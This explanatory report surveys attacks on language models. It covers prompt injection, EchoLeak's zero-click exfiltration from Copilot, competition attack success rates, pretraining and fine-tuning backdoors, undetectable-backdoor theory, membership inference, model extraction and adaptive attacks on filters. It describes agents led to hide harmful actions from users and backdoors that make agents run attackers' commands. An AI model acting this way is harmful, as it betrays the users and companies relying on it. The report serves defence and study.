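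### Prompt injection and the comparison with databases

An email assistant's code puts the builders' instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one prompt. Many security professionals therefore see prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. On 8 December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned against this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He objected that it leads people to expect a similar fix.

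Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. A poorly designed website builds each command by inserting whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor who enters SQL instead of a name can then change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of such attacks in the 2010s.

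Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with blanks in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database parses the command before filling the blanks, so nothing in the text can change the command. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, but safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches.

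Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The builders' instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email go through the same calculation. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, train the model to give its instructions priority over anything in the email, or scan the email for suspicious content. David C thought these measures were worth taking, but argued that they all impose a distinction on a technology that does not make it, so it is very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

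He proposed thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Norm Hardy's classic example from 1988 was a compiler, a program that translates code. It was allowed to write to a protected directory because it kept its usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who wasn't allowed to change that file asked the compiler to save some output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

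Engineers can fix a compiler like that by making it use the user's permissions for any file the user names. This fix is harder to apply in the code around a language model. When the model generates a request to send an email, nobody can reliably tell whether the user's words or the stranger's led to it, so the code has no reliable way to select the right person's permissions. This is why David C called the model *inherently* confusable. He advised builders to assume the worst case, in which a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. For the email assistant, that means considering what would happen if any stranger could send emails from the user's account. If that would be intolerable, the job may not suit a language model.

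The argument shows that nothing in a standard language model *guarantees* the separation of instructions from data, but not how often the separation fails. A model could in principle predict so well that it almost never did. Others agree about the cause, though their agreement doesn't establish the failure rate either. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, who contributes to the software-security project OWASP and works for a company that sells AI security, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a June 2026 conference. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to misplaced trust. However, Chu sorted the papers alone, and a category as broad as misplaced trust will fit many attacks.

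### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retraces the attack from Aim's account.

The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained an outsider's instruction to Copilot. The instruction took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then picked sensitive details out of the retrieved material and wrote them into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent the address, including those details, to the attacker. The email also told Copilot not to mention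 the email, so the employee would have seen, at most, an image that failed to load.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this. A classifier scanned incoming text for prompt injection, but it missed the email because Aim's researchers had worded it as a request to a human reader. A filter stripped outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The page that showed the answers loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from anywhere on request, so the researchers sent the data through that.

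Copilot could not send email on its own, so in that respect it followed the principle of least privilege. But loading an image also sends a message to the image's host, and Microsoft's controls on that route had a gap. Complete mediation would have covered that route, including requests that another Microsoft service made on Copilot's behalf.

Microsoft started repairs in the spring and finished them in May. It made them on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. EchoLeak shows that an outsider could have stolen a company's data this way, but Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

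EchoLeak was not the first flaw of this kind in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024, in which a malicious email led Copilot to search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data left only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim had EchoLeak, which needed no click. Microsoft then began removing the links and images that EchoLeak relied on. According to Reddy and Gujral, it reportedly also added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These options make Copilot less useful, since it may ignore an email the employee wanted it to read, but they address the underlying problem that outside messages can mislead Copilot, rather than blocking one more way for data to leave.

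In August 2025, OpenAI fixed a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and can read a user's Gmail. The request containing the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own machines.

### How often attackers fool current agents

The broadest public measurement of indirect prompt injection comes from a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to fool 13 models, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. British and American government institutes took part, as did several developers of the models under attack.

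Each contestant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in some code. To succeed, they usually had to get the agent both to take a particular harmful action and to give its user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one possible scenario, a user asks the email assistant whether any urgent messages have arrived. A marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline.

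About 3% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because contestants could keep trying, even a 0.5% rate let them eventually succeed against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and they succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The contestants were not running out of ideas, since successes kept arriving at a roughly steady rate throughout.

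Dziemian and colleagues then tried a selection of the successful attacks on other models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. A single template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The cause is more likely to be something the models share than a mistake at one company, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect the way developers train models to follow instructions. A model's capability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks.

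The test favoured the attackers because they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real outsider would have to guess. But it was also easier on the agents than real use would be, because each attack had to work within a single turn. Some agents keep a memory between sessions, and text planted there can influence what they do weeks later. Chu found no benchmark that measured such delayed attacks, so the published rates don't include them.

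Most of those 13 models date from 2025. For newer ones, the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, partly because few competitors publish any. In June 2026, the technology site VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents and found that Anthropic had tested for prompt injection in four settings, with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score from one setting, using known attacks, and Google had published nothing on the subject for its Gemini 3 models.

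The Fable 5.1 system card contains two very different sets of results. One comes from a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan collected from its competitions and ran on models that contestants had not targeted. The other comes from Shade, a Gray Swan attack program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained the newest version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each one. The table shows the results for models that could reason before answering. The probes in the last column are detectors that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it.

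| Model | Fixed attacks: chance of success within 15 attempts | Shade: share of attempts that succeeded, no probes | Shade: share of attempts that succeeded, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

On the fixed attacks, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most others scored between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Claude models ran with some of Anthropic's general safeguards on, while Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included.

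The contrast between the columns matters more than the ranking. A model that almost never failed against a library of old attacks failed more than half the time against Shade, a program trained on the test's own scenarios. Anthropic regards Shade's advantages as unrealistic, since a real attacker does not know the target's set-up in such detail and risks detection with every attempt. That is a reasonable point about the percentages, but even with the probes on, Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

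Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in that test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect requests related to hacking and send them to the older model, which happened with about 64% of the requests. Shade did not succeed once in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is impressive, but the diverted requests may have included attacks that would have worked on Fable 5.1 too. Anthropic had added the classifier to stop users from misusing the model, but in this test it sent attackers' instructions to a model that was easier to fool.

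### Is the weakness permanent?

David C's case would be much weaker if someone built a model that kept instructions and data apart, and several groups have tried. Sizhe Chen and colleagues developed a training method called SecAlign, which uses prompts whose data contains a planted instruction. For each prompt, they showed the model one answer that obeyed the planted instruction and one that ignored it, and trained it to prefer the second. In their own tests, SecAlign brought attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those used in training.

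SecAlign-70B, Meta's version for a large open-weight model, was one of the 13 models in Gray Swan's competition. Participants could adapt their attacks to it, and they fooled it too. Their successes came faster somewhere between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts, perhaps because someone found a strategy that worked and others reused it. As a group, the open-weight models, including SecAlign-70B, did worse than those from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose training methods are not public.

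Egor Zverev and colleagues changed the architecture instead. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Their 2025 design, ASIDE, rotates that list by 90 degrees if the token belongs to the data, so the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it came from an instruction or an email. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special training against attacks. ASIDE is a good counterexample to the claim that the technology inherently makes no distinction between the two. But the model still has to learn from examples how to use the distinction, and there is no guarantee that it will learn to do so correctly.

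However tokens are marked, the contents of an email have to influence what the assistant does, or there would be no point in reading it. If the plumber writes "please confirm by Thursday", that is both information about the plumber and a request. Whether the assistant should act on the request depends on what the user wanted, and users often want it to. A database doesn't have this problem, because a website visitor's surname is never meant to work as a command. To separate information from commands perfectly in email, someone would first have to specify which requests in other people's messages an assistant should fulfil.

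More training data may not be enough either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes research in which training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of repeats of a single attack.

The best evidence that the problem isn't permanent is how quickly some attack success rates have fallen. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases. In the later tests of Fable 5.1, Shade got through in only two of 14 such scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. The Decoder reported a success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's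 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the document.

A score of zero successful attacks, however, depends on the attacker. Opus 4.6 had also scored zero in February, over 200 attempts in a coding environment. Later in the year, the new version of Shade fooled more recent Claude models in nearly all of its coding scenarios. Anthropic also ran a browser test on Opus 5, using attacks people had developed against an older model. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios. With safeguards, none did, but nobody had adapted the attacks to the newer models.

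The evidence doesn't support calling prompt injection "permanent", and it supports calling it "solved" even less. Developers have made it much rarer in several settings, but nobody has shown a general-purpose agent that withstands attackers who keep adapting. Even a very low success rate leaves a problem that parameterised queries do not, because an attacker can send the same email to any number of people. On the fixed benchmark, a single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time. If that rate held for ordinary inboxes, a stranger who emailed 100,000 people who use such an assistant could expect to take over about 100 of their assistants.

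## Attacks on training data and theft of what a model holds

An attacker who gets text into the training data can tamper with a model before it is finished, whereas a stranger who emails an assistant has to fool the finished model. Every product built on the tampered model may inherit the result. Other attackers don't change the model but try to extract information from it, such as a patient's record from its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The stage matters most for comparing early and late protection, because a developer can remove a bad document before training but can't take back a record that someone has already copied.

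### How a few documents plant a backdoor

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the model behaves. Some attackers only want to make the model perform worse. Others want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An email assistant with a backdoor might work normally for months, then forward the inbox to a stranger when a message contains a particular phrase. The phrase doesn't have to look like an instruction, so a filter for prompt injection may miss it.

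Suppose 250 web pages contain an odd string of characters followed by nonsense. Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to improve its predictions of the next piece of text. Making nonsense more likely after the odd string improves predictions on those 250 pages and hardly changes predictions on the others, where the string doesn't occur. Millions of clean pages therefore do little to remove the resulting backdoor. Ordinary tests miss it for the same reason. If none of a test's 10,000 questions contains the string, the score doesn't show how the model responds to it.

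Poison could still give itself away by making the model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, worked out how large that effect should be. Suppose training on clean data ends at parameters θ₀, where the error *L* on clean data is as low as it can get. If a small share *p* of the data is poisoned, the parameters shift by a distance roughly proportional to *p*. At the bottom of a smooth valley the ground rises with the square of the distance, so the error rises by

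*L*(θₚ) − *L*(θ₀) ≈ *C p*²

where *C* is a constant. If *p* is 0.1%, then *p*² is one in a million. The models that Halder and colleagues trained got worse in proportion to a fractional power of *p* instead of its exact square, so the formula is a simplification. They also planted no triggers and measured only general quality.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, large models would be hard to poison, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and more data for larger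 models, in proportion to their size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times.

Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

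The team chose gibberish because it does little harm and is easy to measure right after pretraining. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The team got a similar result when it fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack.

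The study left open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later followed backdoors through the whole training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that an agent would run an attacker's command, then used only clean data for the remaining stages. With one kind of trigger, text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest did so on 13.1%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

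That attack took about 500,000 documents rather than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a rarer trigger, which the attacker would have to put in front of the agent. The success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%, with one training run at each level. A few hundred documents can make a model produce gibberish, but planting a useful attack on an agent seems to take many more.

Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 paper on attacks at successive training stages, describes an experiment in which about 90 poisoned examples of refusals were enough to create a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Training on clean preference data then stopped the backdoor from working. Diluting poisoned examples with clean ones is less reliable. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a backdoor made models answer in German when a particular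 name appeared. With 1,500 poisoned examples among 400,000 clean ones, it still worked 42% to 62% of the time. With 500 poisoned examples, enough clean data weakened it.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the harder part. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that public comment sections are a feasible route, even after developers clean the pages they collect. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), reports that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned web images, costs about $60. Developers already filter training data for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out, but a filter against poison would have to catch nearly every bad document.

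### Inspecting a finished model

A company that receives a finished model can use scanners to find many simple backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with one type of backdoor and none of 13 clean models, without being given the triggers in advance. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, from the parameters alone.

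Neither method works on every backdoor. An attacker who knows how Khilar's method picks out suspicious tokens can train a model to evade it. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model reproducing some of its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that idea and found that only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor.

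Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no scanner can find every backdoor, under standard assumptions from cryptography. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly builds in a way to turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few minor digits of the application, and sells this service to applicants. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *T* that runs in a reasonable time,

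| Pr[*T* flags the backdoored model] − Pr[*T* flags an honest model] | is negligible.

The bank can do little better than guess. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of this result, which differ in what the bank can see.

If the bank can only send in applications and read the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any model. The company uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The model treats some digits of each application as a possible signature on the rest, and approves the loan if the signature is valid. The bank could run tests for years without finding a valid signature by chance. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. However, a bank that inspected the inside of the model might see the part that checks signatures.

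In the second version, the bank can read every parameter and all the training data, but the method covers only a few simple kinds of network. One such network adds many cosine terms, each with randomly drawn weights, and approves or rejects an application according to the sign of the total. A dishonest company draws the weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an application shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and no efficient algorithm is assumed in the proof to solve those problems. The company could do all this while running the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, as long as it chose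 the random numbers.

A language model is very different from a single layer of random cosines. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the full-access result to a class of deeper networks, but the first layer must still be random and stay fixed during training. Their backdoor also has a different effect, making two very different inputs look almost the same to the model. They also pointed out that someone without the key to the cosine construction can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models in theory, but the cryptographic technique they used is far too slow for practical use.

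The theorem also concerns a dishonest trainer, not an outsider who slips documents into an honest developer's data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning alone would probably leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers backdoors that enter only through the labels on poisoned examples. It proves that a defender with full access to the model, and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can reconstruct the trigger rule by repeating the attacker's training. That helps an investigator after an attack, but a defender who suspects nothing has no such examples.

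A scan is therefore worth running for a buyer, because a positive result can stop a bad purchase. A negative result is much weaker evidence, particularly if the buyer doesn't trust the trainer, so the buyer still has to decide whose training to rely on and what to let the model do in case the scan missed something.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, used this analogy, which they credit to Or Zamir, to explain how someone might clean a model without detecting its backdoor. They start with a program that adds numbers on a clock face with *n* positions but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute

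(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

The random numbers cancel, so the answer should be the same. The user has called the program three times on scrambled inputs, each time with a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Someone who has tampered with the answer for one particular sum gains little, because the program almost never receives that sum directly.

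Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work on models when the right answers are close to a simple mathematical function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a small decision tree. The methods need no assumptions about what the trainer did. But a user has to know that the task has this structure, and nobody has shown that tasks such as replying to email do. The result makes inspection less important for some simple prediction tasks. For a general-purpose language model, so far it only suggests that an undetectable backdoor might not be permanent.

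### What comes with a downloaded model

A company building a product may download a model, a dataset for fine-tuning, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves. Each carries its maker's decisions, including what data to use and what the model should refuse, along with anything an attacker added. A company that checks only the main model can still install a backdoor with an adapter. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a scanner for adapters that change image generators. The scanner raised no false alarms on clean adapters with matching training settings.

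Two US House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have made a political argument out of this dependence. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China warned that if Chinese open-weight models become embedded in American business, removing them will take years and cost taxpayers billions. The report's examples of companies using these models are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

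The forecast relies on a comparison with telephone networks. In 2012 another House committee warned about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay for its removal. The comparison is only partly convincing. Engineers had to replace physical equipment at each site, whereas a company that reaches its model through a standard interface may only need to change some code and repeat its tests. Replacing a model takes longer if the company has fine-tuned it or built it into devices.

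The chairs also found that much of the use is hard to track, a problem PHP operators also had. But the chairs are arguing for a policy that includes building up American alternatives, and the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), presents it in those terms. The chairs' warning that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how a model behaves applies to models from any country.

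### Getting data out of a model

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, learning that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. The attack works because a model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text that was not in it. An attacker measures how well the model predicts the record, and may compare the result with those from other models trained without that record.

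Large language models often respond only slightly differently to training records and outside ones, since each passage is a tiny part of the data. Researchers score membership inference attacks by the chance of ranking a random training record above a random outside one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters, and it scored below 0.7 in practical settings. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), an attack scored 0.774 on a 70-billion-parameter model in one test. But when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of outside records, it identified under 7% of the training records, and the best other attack identified 12%. These attacks can expose some people, but they can't reliably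 show whether any particular person's data was used.

Extraction attacks recover the training text itself. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers obtained book text from four commercial models, and they didn't need a jailbreak for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. They tested only fourteen books, so the results don't show how much these models memorise overall.

An attacker can also steal a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. For a very simple model, the copy can be exact. If a linear model has 10,000 weights and a constant, and outputs its exact score, an attacker can calculate all 10,001 values from 10,001 well-chosen questions. A copy of a language model is only approximate, but making it can take much less work than developing the original. The two House chairs claim that much of China's apparent progress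 in AI depends on abilities extracted from American models in this way.

### Differential privacy

A company can filter its model's answers for names or copied passages, but the model still holds the information. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the model in the first place. A training method *M*, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

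Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here ε limits privacy loss, not changes to a picture, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are 0, the record makes no difference, and the model can't learn anything from the data. If ε is 1, including the record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. A membership attack that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training data could then catch at most about 2.7% of the training records, however clever the attacker.

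Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can change the parameters at each training step and adding random noise to the combined change. They have to do this during training because differential privacy is defined by comparing what training produces with and without a record. A filter on the finished model can't reverse a record's effect on the parameters. A company that keeps the model on its own servers could add noise to the answers instead, but each additional answer weakens the privacy guarantee.

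The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases. The guarantee also covers one record at a time. If a passage appears in 100 records, the limit becomes 100ε, which gives little protection to the writer of a widely quoted book. For the same reason, differential privacy offers almost no guarantee against 250 poisoned documents, even though it limits the effect of each one. It also doesn't stop anyone from copying the model's general abilities.

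### When the damage can still be undone

NIST classifies poisoning mainly as an attack on a system's availability (whether it works) or integrity (whether it works correctly). It classifies theft, including copying a model, as a privacy compromise. The table lists the attacks in the order a developer or buyer would encounter them.

| Attack | When the damage happens | How to prevent or undo it |
|---|---|---|
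| Poisoned pretraining data | The model learns the behaviour in pretraining, but it harms users only once a trigger appears | Remove the documents before training. Later, retrain or hope that further training removes the backdoor |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | As above, but at a later and cheaper stage | Go back to the earlier model and fine-tune it again on clean data |
| Backdoored model or adapter from a supplier | The buyer takes it on at download, and the trigger may come much later | Reject it before other software depends on it, or replace it later at greater cost |
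| Membership inference and extraction | When the attacker learns the record | Leave the record out or use differential privacy in training. Nobody can undo the disclosure |
| Copying a model through its answers | Gradually, as the attacker collects answers | Limit or block suspicious use while it is going on. Nobody can recall the finished copy |

Anthropic argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then examine both the data and the model. With theft, the developer has to move first. Once a company releases an open-weight model, attackers can keep trying extraction methods on the same parameters indefinitely, including methods invented after the model's training.

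## Filters and instructions added around a finished model

Most companies that build products on a language model buy access to a finished one, so they control only its input and what happens to its output. The protections they add at this point are cheap, quick to install, and replaceable without changing the model. They are also a direct test of the second premise, that protection added late leaves a weakness in place and adaptive attackers get past it.

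### What builders add

The simplest addition is a longer system prompt, the standing instructions that builders put before everything else the model reads. The builders of an email assistant might add a sentence telling the model to ignore instructions it finds in emails. They might also put special characters around each email to mark it as untrusted, or repeat the user's request after the email. All of this reaches the model as more text, so it makes prompt injection less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

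Builders can also add a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into "safe" and "unsafe". One classifier might scan each email before the assistant's model reads it, and another might scan each reply before the mail code sends it. A classifier can stop a message even after the stranger has fooled the main model, which no instruction can do. But it produces a score, and the builders have to choose the threshold at which it blocks. A low threshold stops more attacks but also more real mail, and a user who misses even a couple of real messages will probably switch the classifier off.

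### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks, and each attempt is independent of the others, like separate rolls of a die. The chance that the filter stops all of *n* attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. With a filter that stops 99.9%, those chances fall to 9.5% and 39%. The attacker then needs about 690 attempts for an even chance of success, instead of 69. This tenfold increase may discourage a person who types each attempt by hand, but not someone who uses a program.

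Current models fail at rates in this range. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's tests, listed the chance of a single jailbreak attempt getting help with chemical weapons in November 2026 as 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second.

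Attempts usually aren't independent, which sometimes helps the defender. A filter that always gives the same text the same score will block the hundredth copy of an email if it blocked the first. Failures can also cluster in a few tasks. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of attempts on one harmful task in ten, and none on the other nine. It still stops 99% of attempts on average, but an attacker with 100 tries at a randomly chosen task succeeds only about 10% of the time, rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance. Something like this seems to have happened in Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, where 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If contestants had spread their 272,000 attempts evenly over the models and scenarios, and every attempt had had the same chance, they would have beaten Opus 4.5 in about 35 of the 37 scenarios, but they beat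 it in only 13. A company can also stop a series of attempts by closing an account after a few blocked requests.

The assumption can also make a filter look better than it is. Attackers learn from each failure, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. Once one attacker succeeds, others can copy the attack. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an attacker who had read about it needed only about one attempt.

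### Broken defences, from images to language

Researchers on adversarial examples learned early that a defence that does well against old attacks can fail against new ones. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting altered pictures. The following year, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them disrupted the calculation an attacker normally uses to decide which way to change each pixel, for instance by adding randomness. The adversarial examples still existed, and once Athalye's group found another way to estimate the directions, six of the seven failed completely and one failed partly.

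Adversarial training, which Madry's group had used on CIFAR-10, was one of the nine defences and held up. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen more defences, even though their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

Defences for language models then went through the same cycle. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had usually tested them on fixed collections of known attacks or with general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and used a large amount of computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of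 the defences.

| Kind of protection | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (3 defences) | Marks some of the text, repeats the user's request, or adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Fine-tunes the model to resist attacks that developers have collected or generated | 96% to 100% |
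| Separate filters (4) | Scans text with a second model | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Secret checks (2) | Tests for tampering in a way the attacker is not supposed to know | One failed in every case. The other failed 76% of the time, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Of these protections, a small company is most likely to use added instructions. Marking the text or repeating the request cut the success rate of a standard set of old attacks to as low as 1%. These instructions made almost no difference against the adapted attacks, and the same kinds of attack worked as on an unprotected model. For Meta's version of SecAlign, in the second row of the table, the success rate rose from 2% with old attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Contestants in Gray Swan's competition also fooled it.

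The filters failed partly because many of the successful attack texts read like routine office requests, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of real correspondence. Because filters are easy to install, Nasr and colleagues still thought they were worth having against unskilled attackers.

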